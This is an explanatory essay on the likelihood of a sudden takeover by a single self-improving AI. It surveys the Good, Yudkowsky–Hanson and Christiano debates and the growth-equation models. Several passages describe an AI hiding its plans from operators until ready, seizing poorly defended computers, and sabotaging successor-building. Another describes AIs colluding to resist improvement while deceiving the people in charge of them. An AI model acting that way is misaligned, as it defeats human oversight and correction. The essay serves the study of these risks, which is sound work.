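# Sudden takeover by a single self-improving AI: how likely it is, and what that means for which AI work to delay

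## The scenario and the five claims it combines

In a sudden single-system takeover, one AI system outgrows all its rivals and seizes control of the world before anyone can respond. People often call this scenario "foom" or "hard takeoff". The scenario depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI, which is then better at building AI. Recursive self-improvement that compresses years of AI progress into months or less is called an intelligence explosion.

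An intelligence explosion could happen without a takeover. AI research could speed up enormously while several companies kept pace with one another, or while every system went on doing what its users wanted. Many researchers think the full scenario is unlikely, and some doubt that an explosion is possible. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the field as divided on the risks and timing of an explosion, and on whether one is possible. The likelihood of the full scenario matters for policy because it affects which AI work people want to delay, and whether they demand mathematical proof that an AI is controllable before anyone builds it or switches it on.

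### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's "foom"

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea several times. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and advised giving the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined people teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He used "explosive" to mean development far faster than any science had yet seen, and guessed that it would happen in 1978.

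Most later writers quote a passage from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argues that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit that last condition.

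By definition, an ultraintelligent machine beats people at everything intellectual, so it would also beat them at designing machines. Good used the word "unquestionably" of what would follow, but gave no figure for how long each round of design would take or how much better each successor would be. He did not particularly fear a single dominant machine. In his 1962 essay, he expected intelligent machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. He wanted there to be only one in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

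Much of the vocabulary comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with defining recursive self-improvement, in 2001 and 2007, as improvement in a system's capacity to improve, and not just in its performance at its tasks. A chess program that adjusts its own settings and plays better has improved itself. The improvement becomes recursive only if the program also gets better at adjusting its settings. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined "hard takeoff" as a move from human-level intelligence or below to superintelligence within days or hours.

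Yudkowsky's blog post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) explains the mechanism by comparison with a bond. An investor who never reinvests the returns gains the same amount each year, so the total gain is linear, y = mt. If the investor buys more bonds with the returns, the total grows in proportion to its current size, dy/dt = my, which is exponential growth. In his view, an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would also feed its gains back into further growth, through several such loops at once. He expected the result either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM", a word that imitates the sound of sudden expansion.

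The post also describes a hypothetical AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then breaks into badly defended computers across the internet. This gives it far more compute (the computing power used to train AI, run it and test research ideas), so each further improvement has a larger effect and its self-improvement speeds up sharply. The economist Robin Hanson disputed this picture in an exchange with Yudkowsky in late 2008, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects.

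### One program, or a company

In Yudkowsky's story, a program changes itself. Recent writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for much less self-contained processes. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. His definition covers the whole range from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, as well as cases in which the gains soon fizzle out. Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a distributed version involving AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure. This process is recursive because the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

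*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in "self-improvement" in a purely structural sense. In the narrow sense, self-improvement means that AI systems produce better code and designs for the next generation, from training algorithms to chips. The paper adds two wider routes, better data and the division of labour among many AI agents.

AI companies tend to reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for the fully autonomous end of the range. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) applies it to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement, and says the company has not reached that point. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave the example of each version of Claude producing the next with no human involved, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Scribner's *What "RSI" means* (2026) also defines the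 term as improvement without human guidance.

So "the company is working on recursive self-improvement" can mean that its engineers use good coding assistants or that its laboratory has no engineers. The term "automated AI research" is useful for the more automated part of that range, where AI systems carry out AI research and engineering with little human supervision.

The choice between the two pictures also affects how plausible a takeover seems. A program that rewrites itself on one cluster of machines might keep everything it learns. A company would have more trouble doing so, because its staff change jobs, its customers see what its models can do, and its rivals buy similar chips. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what exactly the "self" is, and for a company the answer includes thousands of people and a supply chain. This doesn't rule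 out rapid improvement, but it does mean that Yudkowsky's 2008 picture, in which the improver and the thing improved are the same program, does not directly apply to an AI company in 2026.

A working loop does not guarantee an explosion either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that AI systems may become better at improving AI for a few generations without sustained acceleration. The gains have to compound, and each generation takes time and resources. The generation time is the time from one AI system to its improved successor. If it is six months, four generations take two years, however large the gain in each.

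*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) notes that recursive self-improvement stayed theoretical for more than half a century, and lists start-ups that have since been founded to pursue it, including one named Recursive. Their stated aims are evidence of what companies will attempt, but only weak evidence of what will happen when they do.

### Five claims in one story

Sienicki and Sienicki warn that accounts of AI catastrophe often bundle several claims together, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the whole path. Sudden single-system takeover is a good example. It combines at least these claims:

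1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up is so sharp that nobody can react in time.
3. The gain is local, meaning that it stays with one system or project and does not spread to others.
4. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition.
5. The system uses that advantage against human wishes.

Of the five claims, the claim that AI speeds up AI research has the most direct evidence. For example, Salvaggio reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's models recently gained in one year what would earlier have taken two. Doubling the pace is a large effect, but it could happen even if the other four claims were all false.

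To judge whether people can react in time, Sienicki and Sienicki compare the time between important changes in deployed AI with the time people need to assess and respond to each change. If changes come faster than people can respond, people fall behind. Safeguards won't necessarily fail at once, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or the developer may hold back the system until better controls are ready. People also have to notice that something is happening. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* suggested that even six months might leave no time to respond, because the AI could hide until it was ready to act.

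A gain can stay local even when the AI runs as many copies. Ten thousand copies of one model that work for one project and share what they find count as a single system here. The claim would fail if a rival obtained the same improvement, by independent discovery, purchase or theft, before the leader could use it.

A decisive strategic advantage is a demanding condition, and it depends on what the rest of the world can do. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. The entry also distinguishes domination from destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from present and future attack. An AI that could kill a great many people, but that the survivors could then shut down, would not have such an advantage.

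The last claim corresponds to Good's condition that the machine be docile. If an AI with an overwhelming lead obeyed its developers, power would lie with them or with whichever government controlled them. That could be a disaster for everyone else, but a different one, because people would be in control. Recursive self-improvement adds a further risk because, as Ord notes, a single AI whose goals conflict with people's could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.

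Suppose, purely for illustration, that each claim has a probability of 60%, given that all the claims before it are true. The probability of the whole story is then

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.08, or about 8%.

This calculation illustrates the structure of the scenario and is not an estimate of its probability. Anyone who puts each claim at 90% gets 59%, so the scenario is not refuted just because it requires several claims to be true. The arithmetic is more useful for showing how much a given piece of evidence can change the product. Proof that AI speeds up AI research would raise the first claim from 60% to 100% and the product from about 8% to about 13%. The product would rise further only if the same evidence also made one of the later claims more likely.

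It is easy to forget the condition "given that all the claims before it are true", and forgetting it can make the answer too low. Rivals might well copy an improvement if they had two years, but they may not have even two weeks if AI progress is already too fast for anyone to react. The gain is then more likely to stay local than it would seem if that claim were considered alone.

### Fast growth and sudden jumps

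None of the five claims specifies the shape of the capability curve. A discontinuity is a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend predicted, and growth can be fast without one. Suppose the best AI gains 10 points on a test in one year, 20 in the next, then 40, then 80. Anyone who had plotted the first three years could have predicted the fourth. If the AI instead gained 10 points in each of the first three years, and one new system then added 80 in a week, no one could have predicted that jump from the earlier trend.

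Yudkowsky expected jumps in AI progress and thought one was likely when an AI first understood AI research well enough to do it as human researchers do. He thought another could come from what AI researchers call an overhang, a stock of unused chips or ideas that could cause a jump, for example when a restriction ends. In the overhang he described, computers had advanced far beyond anyone's understanding of how to make them think, so the hardware would already exist when a breakthrough in understanding came.

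If AI capability grows steadily, even very fast, slightly weaker systems exist before the dangerous one. People can learn from their failures, and rivals are likely to have systems nearly as good. A sudden jump skips this stage. The distinction can blur in practice, because progress that is smooth inside a laboratory could still reach the public as a jump. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement would allow larger steps in capability from one released model to the next, depriving society of the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

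### Two rival scenarios

In the fast and shared scenario, several developers go through an intelligence explosion at roughly the same time. Each has powerful automated AI research, and none gets far enough ahead to overcome the rest. People could still lose control, perhaps to many systems at once, or because developers in a race skip precautions that each would have taken alone. The line between this scenario and a single-system takeover can also shift, because a shared race may turn into one that a single developer wins. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If progress runs ten times faster, a rival three months behind is missing as much progress as two and a half years would have produced at the old pace.

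In the slow, spread-out scenario, people hand decisions to many AI systems over years, and institutions come to depend on them. This requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a single leader. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could transfer authority to AI, gradually lose influence, and reach a point where they have no realistic way to regain it. They stress that delegation alone does not lead there, since people may keep the right to decide and the ability to replace the systems they use. But the loss can become permanent without anyone seizing control, and stopping one runaway project would not prevent it.

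## Arguments from principle, for and against

For decades no AI system could do useful AI research, so people who argued about a sudden takeover had to reason from general principles about how feedback behaves, how human brains evolved and how new technologies usually develop. Much of that reasoning comes from three exchanges involving Yudkowsky. He debated Robin Hanson in 2008, and in 2021 he argued with two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. Christiano had taken up the case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In these exchanges, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

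Most of their arguments concern two of the five claims, that nobody can react in time and that the gain stays local. All four men expected AI to speed up AI research at some point. The legal scholar Peter Salib later questioned whether a capable AI would want to do so.

### Fizzle or explosion

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected self-improvement either to peter out or to explode, with little in between. Progress was fairly steady when evolution improved brains and when human brains improved technology, but in both cases the improver stayed roughly the same. Once the improver itself improves, growth would stay moderate only if diminishing returns cancelled the feedback almost exactly, which he thought unlikely. The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* also calls this argument the "continuous takeoff keyhole".

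In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. At 0.999 the reaction dies away, and at 1.001 it grows without limit.

The comparison establishes a threshold, but growth just above it need not be fast. At a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles after about 693 generations. That takes little time in a nuclear pile, where a generation lasts a fraction of a second. If an AI generation took six months, the same factor would give one doubling in about 350 years. The speed of growth depends on how far the factor is above 1 and how long a generation takes, and the argument gives no value for either.

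The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, also found the nuclear comparison confusing, because neutrons decay while an AI keeps the improvements it has made. He preferred to imagine a man with an editable computer for a brain, who needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. The second change might take longer, because he has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer. An explosion requires the second effect to outweigh the first repeatedly.

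A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* asked how Yudkowsky could call the moderate outcome unlikely after saying that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff. The two statements can both be true, since one can judge that only a narrow range of laws of diminishing returns would produce a moderate outcome without knowing which law holds. But this makes the moderate outcome unlikely only if the possible laws are spread widely on both sides of that range, and Yudkowsky gave no evidence about that spread.

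Others expect self-improvement to stall. *Why AI may not foom* argues that a program that is already 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice, and that programmers get most of the gains early, when they choose the general form of the algorithm. This limit holds for a program with one fixed task, but it is weak evidence about AI as long as nobody knows how efficient today's systems are. At 0.1% efficiency, there would be room for almost ten doublings. The calculation also ignores the possibility that an AI could learn to do new things. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, draws on data and concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Whether it would depends more on growth models and measurements than on logic.

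### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a sudden jump is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but less than a tenth of the impact on their environment. Evolution selected early humans for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, yet much the same brains could later build nuclear plants. So a modest change in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do, and AI developers might find such a change.

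Alexander points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but the first increase made little difference to the world. If developers keep multiplying the size of their models, most of the increases might matter just as little and one might matter much more. He also compares timescales, though he admits that this comparison is forced. The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals spread, and the same share of AI's history since 1955 is roughly one year.

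Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for doing science, making tools or accumulating culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unmade for millions of years. AI developers want useful systems, so they will make such changes as soon as they find them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but only because nobody had been trying to sell anything.

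Yudkowsky replied that evolution's target doesn't matter much. He argued that because humans exist, there must be designs that a small addition would make much more capable across a very wide range of tasks, and developers could hit on one whatever they were aiming for. Others have continued the debate, with little change in views. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's answer, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* defended Christiano by arguing that even developers as clumsy as evolution would make steady progress in usefulness, as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness.

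In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson questions the history. He reads the research on human uniqueness as showing that several modest brain improvements, with no clear difference in architecture, led to language and cultural evolution. On that reading, people came to dominate because knowledge accumulated across many brains over a long time.

The evolution analogy is good evidence that general ability can rise sharply after a small change in design, but it is a single case, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the gain would stay with one AI project, because AI companies can learn from one another, whereas chimpanzees had no way of copying a human brain.

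### A missing insight

Some inventions hardly work until the last piece is in place. If general intelligence is one of them, the team that finds the last piece could go from a modestly useful system to an enormously powerful one while its rivals' systems were still only modestly useful. Yudkowsky gave the first critical nuclear pile and the Wright brothers' aeroplane as examples of such inventions. The Wrights had prototypes, but these were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. He also named two DeepMind systems, the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, which in his view combined many pieces that only DeepMind knew how to put together.

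Christiano thought such cases uncommon and said that past AI applications had owed rather little to key insights. He attributed the leap in Go to a jump in spending, because a large team at a rich company had taken on a problem in which few people had invested much. He expected the developers of the most powerful AI to face an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, leaving few cheap leaps. How often technologies have jumped is a historical question, but his answer suggests looking at how much effort has already gone into a field.

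Yudkowsky also sketched how an insight could lead to an intelligence explosion. Somebody assembles the pieces of a working mind, then builds one 100 times as large by adding 100 times as many chips. The larger mind has more brainpower than went into its own design, so it can design something better. This requires a large stock of unused chips, or chips that the developer can quickly divert from other work. It also requires the insight to stay with one team for as long as the jump takes, though another team could have the same idea or overhear it.

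Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, set out to collect every argument for a sudden jump, but wrote in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018) that she did not yet find any of them very compelling. She thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the subject gave a local takeoff a substantial probability. A takeover without a jump seemed possible to her, but less likely.

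### Many small pieces, widely shared

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns tools good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to carry on until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* that tools sometimes improve one another in bursts, but that the bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

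The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. A few years later it had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson did not think a few more key insights would have saved the team, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

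His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ability comes mainly from a great many small pieces of knowledge, and few of them matter much alone.
2. A large community that trades and copies collects these pieces faster than one isolated project can.
3. A project that shares will therefore have rivals close behind it, and a project that keeps to itself will fall behind.

Engelbart is a weak test of this because his researchers' brains stayed the same even as their tools improved. Yudkowsky put most weight on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. Hanson saw no reason to think that AIs would gain more from their past successes than teams of people with tools do.

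The second premise is the most vulnerable. Thousands of copies of one AI could form a community of their own and share every small insight immediately. But if many of the pieces come from customers, specialist suppliers or slow physical experiments, copies in one data centre can't produce them by thinking. So the premise depends largely on where the pieces come from, which neither man settled in 2008.

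Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on what to examine. Hanson listed features of a competition that affect how far the winner gets ahead. A lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It shrinks if information leaks, if competitors share technical standards, or if they need supplies from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. He pointed out that several companies can use the same good design, but an AI that took over poorly defended computers could keep other AIs out of them. Hanson expected leaks and shared standards to keep the gaps small, as he thought they had in farming and industry.

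In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson gave a version of the sudden scenario a probability of much less than 1%. He argued that advances rarely come in very large steps, rarely improve abilities broadly, and rarely stay secret within one project for long, and that the scenario needs all three at once. It also needs the AI to become an agent with radically changed values without the owners who test and monitor it noticing.

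If one advance in ten had each of the three features, and the features were unrelated, one in a thousand would have all three. But the features may well be related. A large and broad enough advance would work quickly, so its owner would not have to keep it secret for long, and testers would have less time to notice a change. Hanson's figure is therefore more convincing for an AI that needs years of secrecy than for one that needs weeks.

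Hanson still takes rapid change seriously. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting AI to be the most likely cause of a shift to much faster economic growth, possibly with an even faster phase a year or two later. He expected the first shift to take about a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch problems. He rejects the idea that one project would make the shift alone. AI Impacts recorded that he might change his mind if shown examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to performance.

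### The slightly worse system

Christiano's argument needs fewer assumptions about how intelligence works. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. It would be almost as useful, so companies would have strong reasons to build and sell it. A developer who can build an AI capable of taking over the world could have spent half as much six months earlier on one capable of radically transforming it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. So when the most powerful system arrives, other people will already be using systems nearly as strong, and to take over, it will have to overcome those systems as well as unaided humans.

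To make the view testable, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. World output now takes about 25 years to double, according to Alexander.

Yudkowsky disputed the inference from "slightly worse" to "almost as useful". He argued that no earlier company with 95% of Amazon's ideas reached a tenth of its value, and that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. Some goals also have thresholds, so a small gain in ability can completely change an AI's behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they might still catch it, while an AI that can hide everything may act against them.

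Smooth progress on one measure can also look sudden on another. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would put the weaker systems to wide use in time. He noted that researchers can design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic. He expected regulation to hold back useful AI in the same way, so world output would stay on its old trend until an AI arrived that could ignore the regulators. This is a fair objection to Christiano's economic test, but a weaker objection to the argument behind it. Rival companies and governments could have nearly equal AI in their laboratories, and could use it to resist a takeover, even if it had not affected world output.

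Christiano argued that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be a month, or an hour. Christiano asked why AI should overtake human researchers only when it could double its ability in seconds, and not when it was about as fast as they were. He described a milestone at which AI makes people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. The pace might double again six months later, then three months after that, and so on.

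Yudkowsky asked whether one slow group, such as journal editors, could keep output from ever doubling. Christiano replied that he meant total output, with all the real bottlenecks included, so he would be wrong if human gatekeepers always prevented the doubling.

Even this gradual course is extremely fast. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the intervals would be 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... months, which never add up to more than a year. In practice, something would slow the process down before then. In Christiano's gradual scenario, there would be warning before the milestone and other AIs of similar ability after it, but not much time. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

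As an exception, Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day began to. Systems already good at the work would start on it all at once, with no earlier stage when mediocre systems did it. A ban on automated AI research that ended abruptly could create this situation.

Alexander sided mostly with Christiano. He supposed that some laboratories already get much of their work from interns but still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems, so an AI system could be capable enough to do two-thirds of AI research but not all of it. A long period of gradual progress makes a sudden jump in the near future less likely, though it can't rule one out. The two views are hard to test against each other because they predict much the same thing until the jump. When Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find forecasts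 on which they disagreed, they spent much of the conversation working out what each other's words meant.

### When the abstraction meets the world

In his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo said that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction, optimisation applied to itself over and over, and had neglected how such abstractions become "messier" in the real world. Ngo found Christiano's case for substantial progress before any self-improvement takeoff fairly strong.

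Yudkowsky called it a truism that everything is messy, and argued that messiness doesn't help with forecasting unless one can tell in which direction it should change the forecast. Ngo thought one could tell, and that messiness makes the conditions in which the abstraction applies less likely.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the objection more concrete. It argues that people who run large organisations see bottlenecks that researchers tend to miss, and that even a clever way round a bottleneck takes time. In the 1990s, Indian drug companies avoided the expensive Western model of research by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture drugs, but they needed years of trials, dealings with regulators and institutional change to reshape the industry.

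Bottlenecks of this kind would slow the spread of AI through the economy more than they would slow an AI improving inside one laboratory, where no regulator approves each change. The laboratory has its own obstacles, such as the supply of chips and the time experiments take. Ngo's objection is strongest when someone can name such an obstacle and say how long it would last. Otherwise, it is mainly a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including forecasts of slow progress.

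### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that the usual argument about AI risk applies equally to an AI that is thinking of building a better one. The argument has three premises: a very capable AI could have almost any goal, it would find power and self-preservation useful whatever its goal, and people do not know how to give it the goals they want (the alignment problem). Salib concludes that an AI would have good reason not to build a successor, because it could not be sure of the successor's goals.

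Giving the successor the same training target would not solve the problem. In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to care about bending metal because bending earned the reward. It then trains a successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but the first AI now has a stronger rival for the metal it wants to bend.

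Salib then asks in what order an AI would acquire three abilities: recognising this danger, improving itself, and aligning its successor. He considers all six possible orders and thinks the order listed here is by far the most likely, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore see the danger and know how to improve itself, but would wait. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, the AI would not need to wait, but people could then probably solve alignment too. Salib predicts a plateau at about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

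An AI at an AI company may not get to decide whether to build its successor, because the company's staff make that decision and tell the AI to help. An AI with no long-term aims of its own has nothing to protect by refusing. An AI that does have such aims might refuse or do the work badly, but its developers could then retrain or replace it. Since they will replace it eventually anyway, helping to build the successor might even be its best chance to influence the successor's goals. Salib acknowledges much of this. He excludes tool-like systems that have no model of their own goals, and warns that people could push AI past human level themselves, or get the same effect by having millions of human-level copies work together.

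An AI could also try to avoid creating a competitor by making exact copies of itself or running on faster hardware, since neither requires new training that could change its goals. Salib answers that a copy is still a competitor if each one wants "the metal that *I* bend", and he expects such goals by default because training usually rewards an AI for its own output. He adds that large groups often act against the aims of their members. But an AI that cared about bent metal, whoever bent it, would welcome the copy. Salib himself regards better hardware as a limited and relatively low-risk form of self-improvement.

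He also argues that AIs might work together to resist improvement. There may be only a few of them at first, and they may be able to inspect one another's code, which could help them coordinate. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building something stronger. That would prevent an intelligence explosion, but only because AIs were already deceiving the people in charge of them.

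Salib's argument is strongest against Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario, in which the AI improves itself on its own initiative. Such an AI would have to trust its own solution to the alignment problem or be willing to gamble. The argument is a much weaker reason to expect restraint from AI systems that do research because a company has told them to.

### What deep learning did to both sides

Neither side of the 2008 debate foresaw how AI would advance. Developers trained large neural networks on more data and more chips, and the networks became much more capable without redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had concentrated on an interesting way for AI to improve, and on his strongest argument against Hanson, and had missed a duller way that came first, which was making progress by using 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem.

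Yudkowsky did not accept that this refuted his argument. He thought it was a correct argument about a different subject, and that self-improvement could still take over once AI was capable enough. Ngo objected that the argument had always needed an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant, and that if this premise was false, the argument was simply wrong. Yudkowsky replied "Sure", and added that he had learned to state such premises aloud.

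The concession matters for the whole scenario because if AI can reach human level through larger and larger training runs, weaker systems will probably come first, and other companies can buy chips too. This favours Christiano's picture, and in another conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky agreed that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to it. But he also thought that events had moved faster than even he had argued, and much faster than Hanson's arguments suggested. One general method now handled Go, protein folding and text, whereas Hanson had led people to expect separate progress in each field.

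Hanson had also expected brain emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains, to come first, and he wrote a book about the economy they would create. As Alexander notes, machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes that forecast look less likely and Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. This counts more against his judgement of where AI would come from than against his claim that improvements come in small pieces and spread, which he did not derive from emulations. Large language models fit part of that claim well, since they learn from vast amounts of text that other people wrote.

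Christiano made the clearest testable prediction in 2021, when he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to speed up programming very significantly long before any takeover. He thought OpenAI's code-writing model Codex was not yet useful. METR more recently estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which resembles the milestone he described, although extra spending and human effort may account for part of the increase. Yudkowsky had already argued in 2021 that primitive systems able to write a simple computer game may well come before systems capable of an intelligence explosion, and that their arrival would not make the explosion any gentler.

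## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Economists use a standard equation to weigh the improver's growing ability against the growing difficulty of further improvements, and several have recently applied it to AI.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for how efficient AI systems are at research. The equation is

dA/dt = k·A^r

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r determines how the speed responds to A. If r = 0, A gains the same amount every year, like the bond whose owner never reinvests. If r = 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1.

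Ord shows how to get r from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.41 if λ = 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes the percentage growth rate fall as A rises.

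Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then the compute available, C, multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it, so L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·(C·A)^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, δ·C^λ is a constant, k, and the equation reduces to the first one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra AI researchers more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

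If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, then r = 1.2. Each time A doubles, the number of AI researchers also doubles, which raises A's percentage growth rate by 41%. But new ideas also become harder to find, which lowers the rate by 19%. Together, these effects raise it by about 15%. If β is 0.7 instead, then r = 0.8, and each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%.

The table shows what happens to A if it starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

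| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 4.5 | 24.8 | 90.0 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

For r = 1.2, A reaches infinity after exactly five years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Each small increase dA takes dA/A^1.2 years, and these times add up to 1/0.2 = 5 years as A goes from 1 to infinity. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or asymptote, at year five.

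Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this will really happen. Exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve, and growth of this kind would run into limits too, such as the best possible silicon chip or a shortage of training data. The equation can still be useful for describing growth before the limit. If A could never exceed 100,000, the last line of the table would be wrong, but the lines for the first four years might be roughly right.

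The three columns are also hard to tell apart early on. After one year they range from 2.5 to 3.1, and ordinary measurement error could hide that difference.

Researchers can't observe λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β from history. If AI efficiency and research labour have both grown at steady percentage rates, then the growth in labour just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Then λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. The ratio is above 1 exactly when Ord's r is above 1. Much of the literature also uses the letter r for this ratio, so it's clearer to call it the return on research. In the two worked cases it is 1.67 and 0.71.

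*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of this return, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include values below 1, while the range for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that returns of 1.2 to 1.9 would raise the pace of progress tenfold within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. These figures hold only if AI does all AI research, the return stays at that level and nothing else slows progress. They call the evidence limited, and the three conditions are demanding. Most of the other models add something that could slow progress.

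### When the loop runs in rounds

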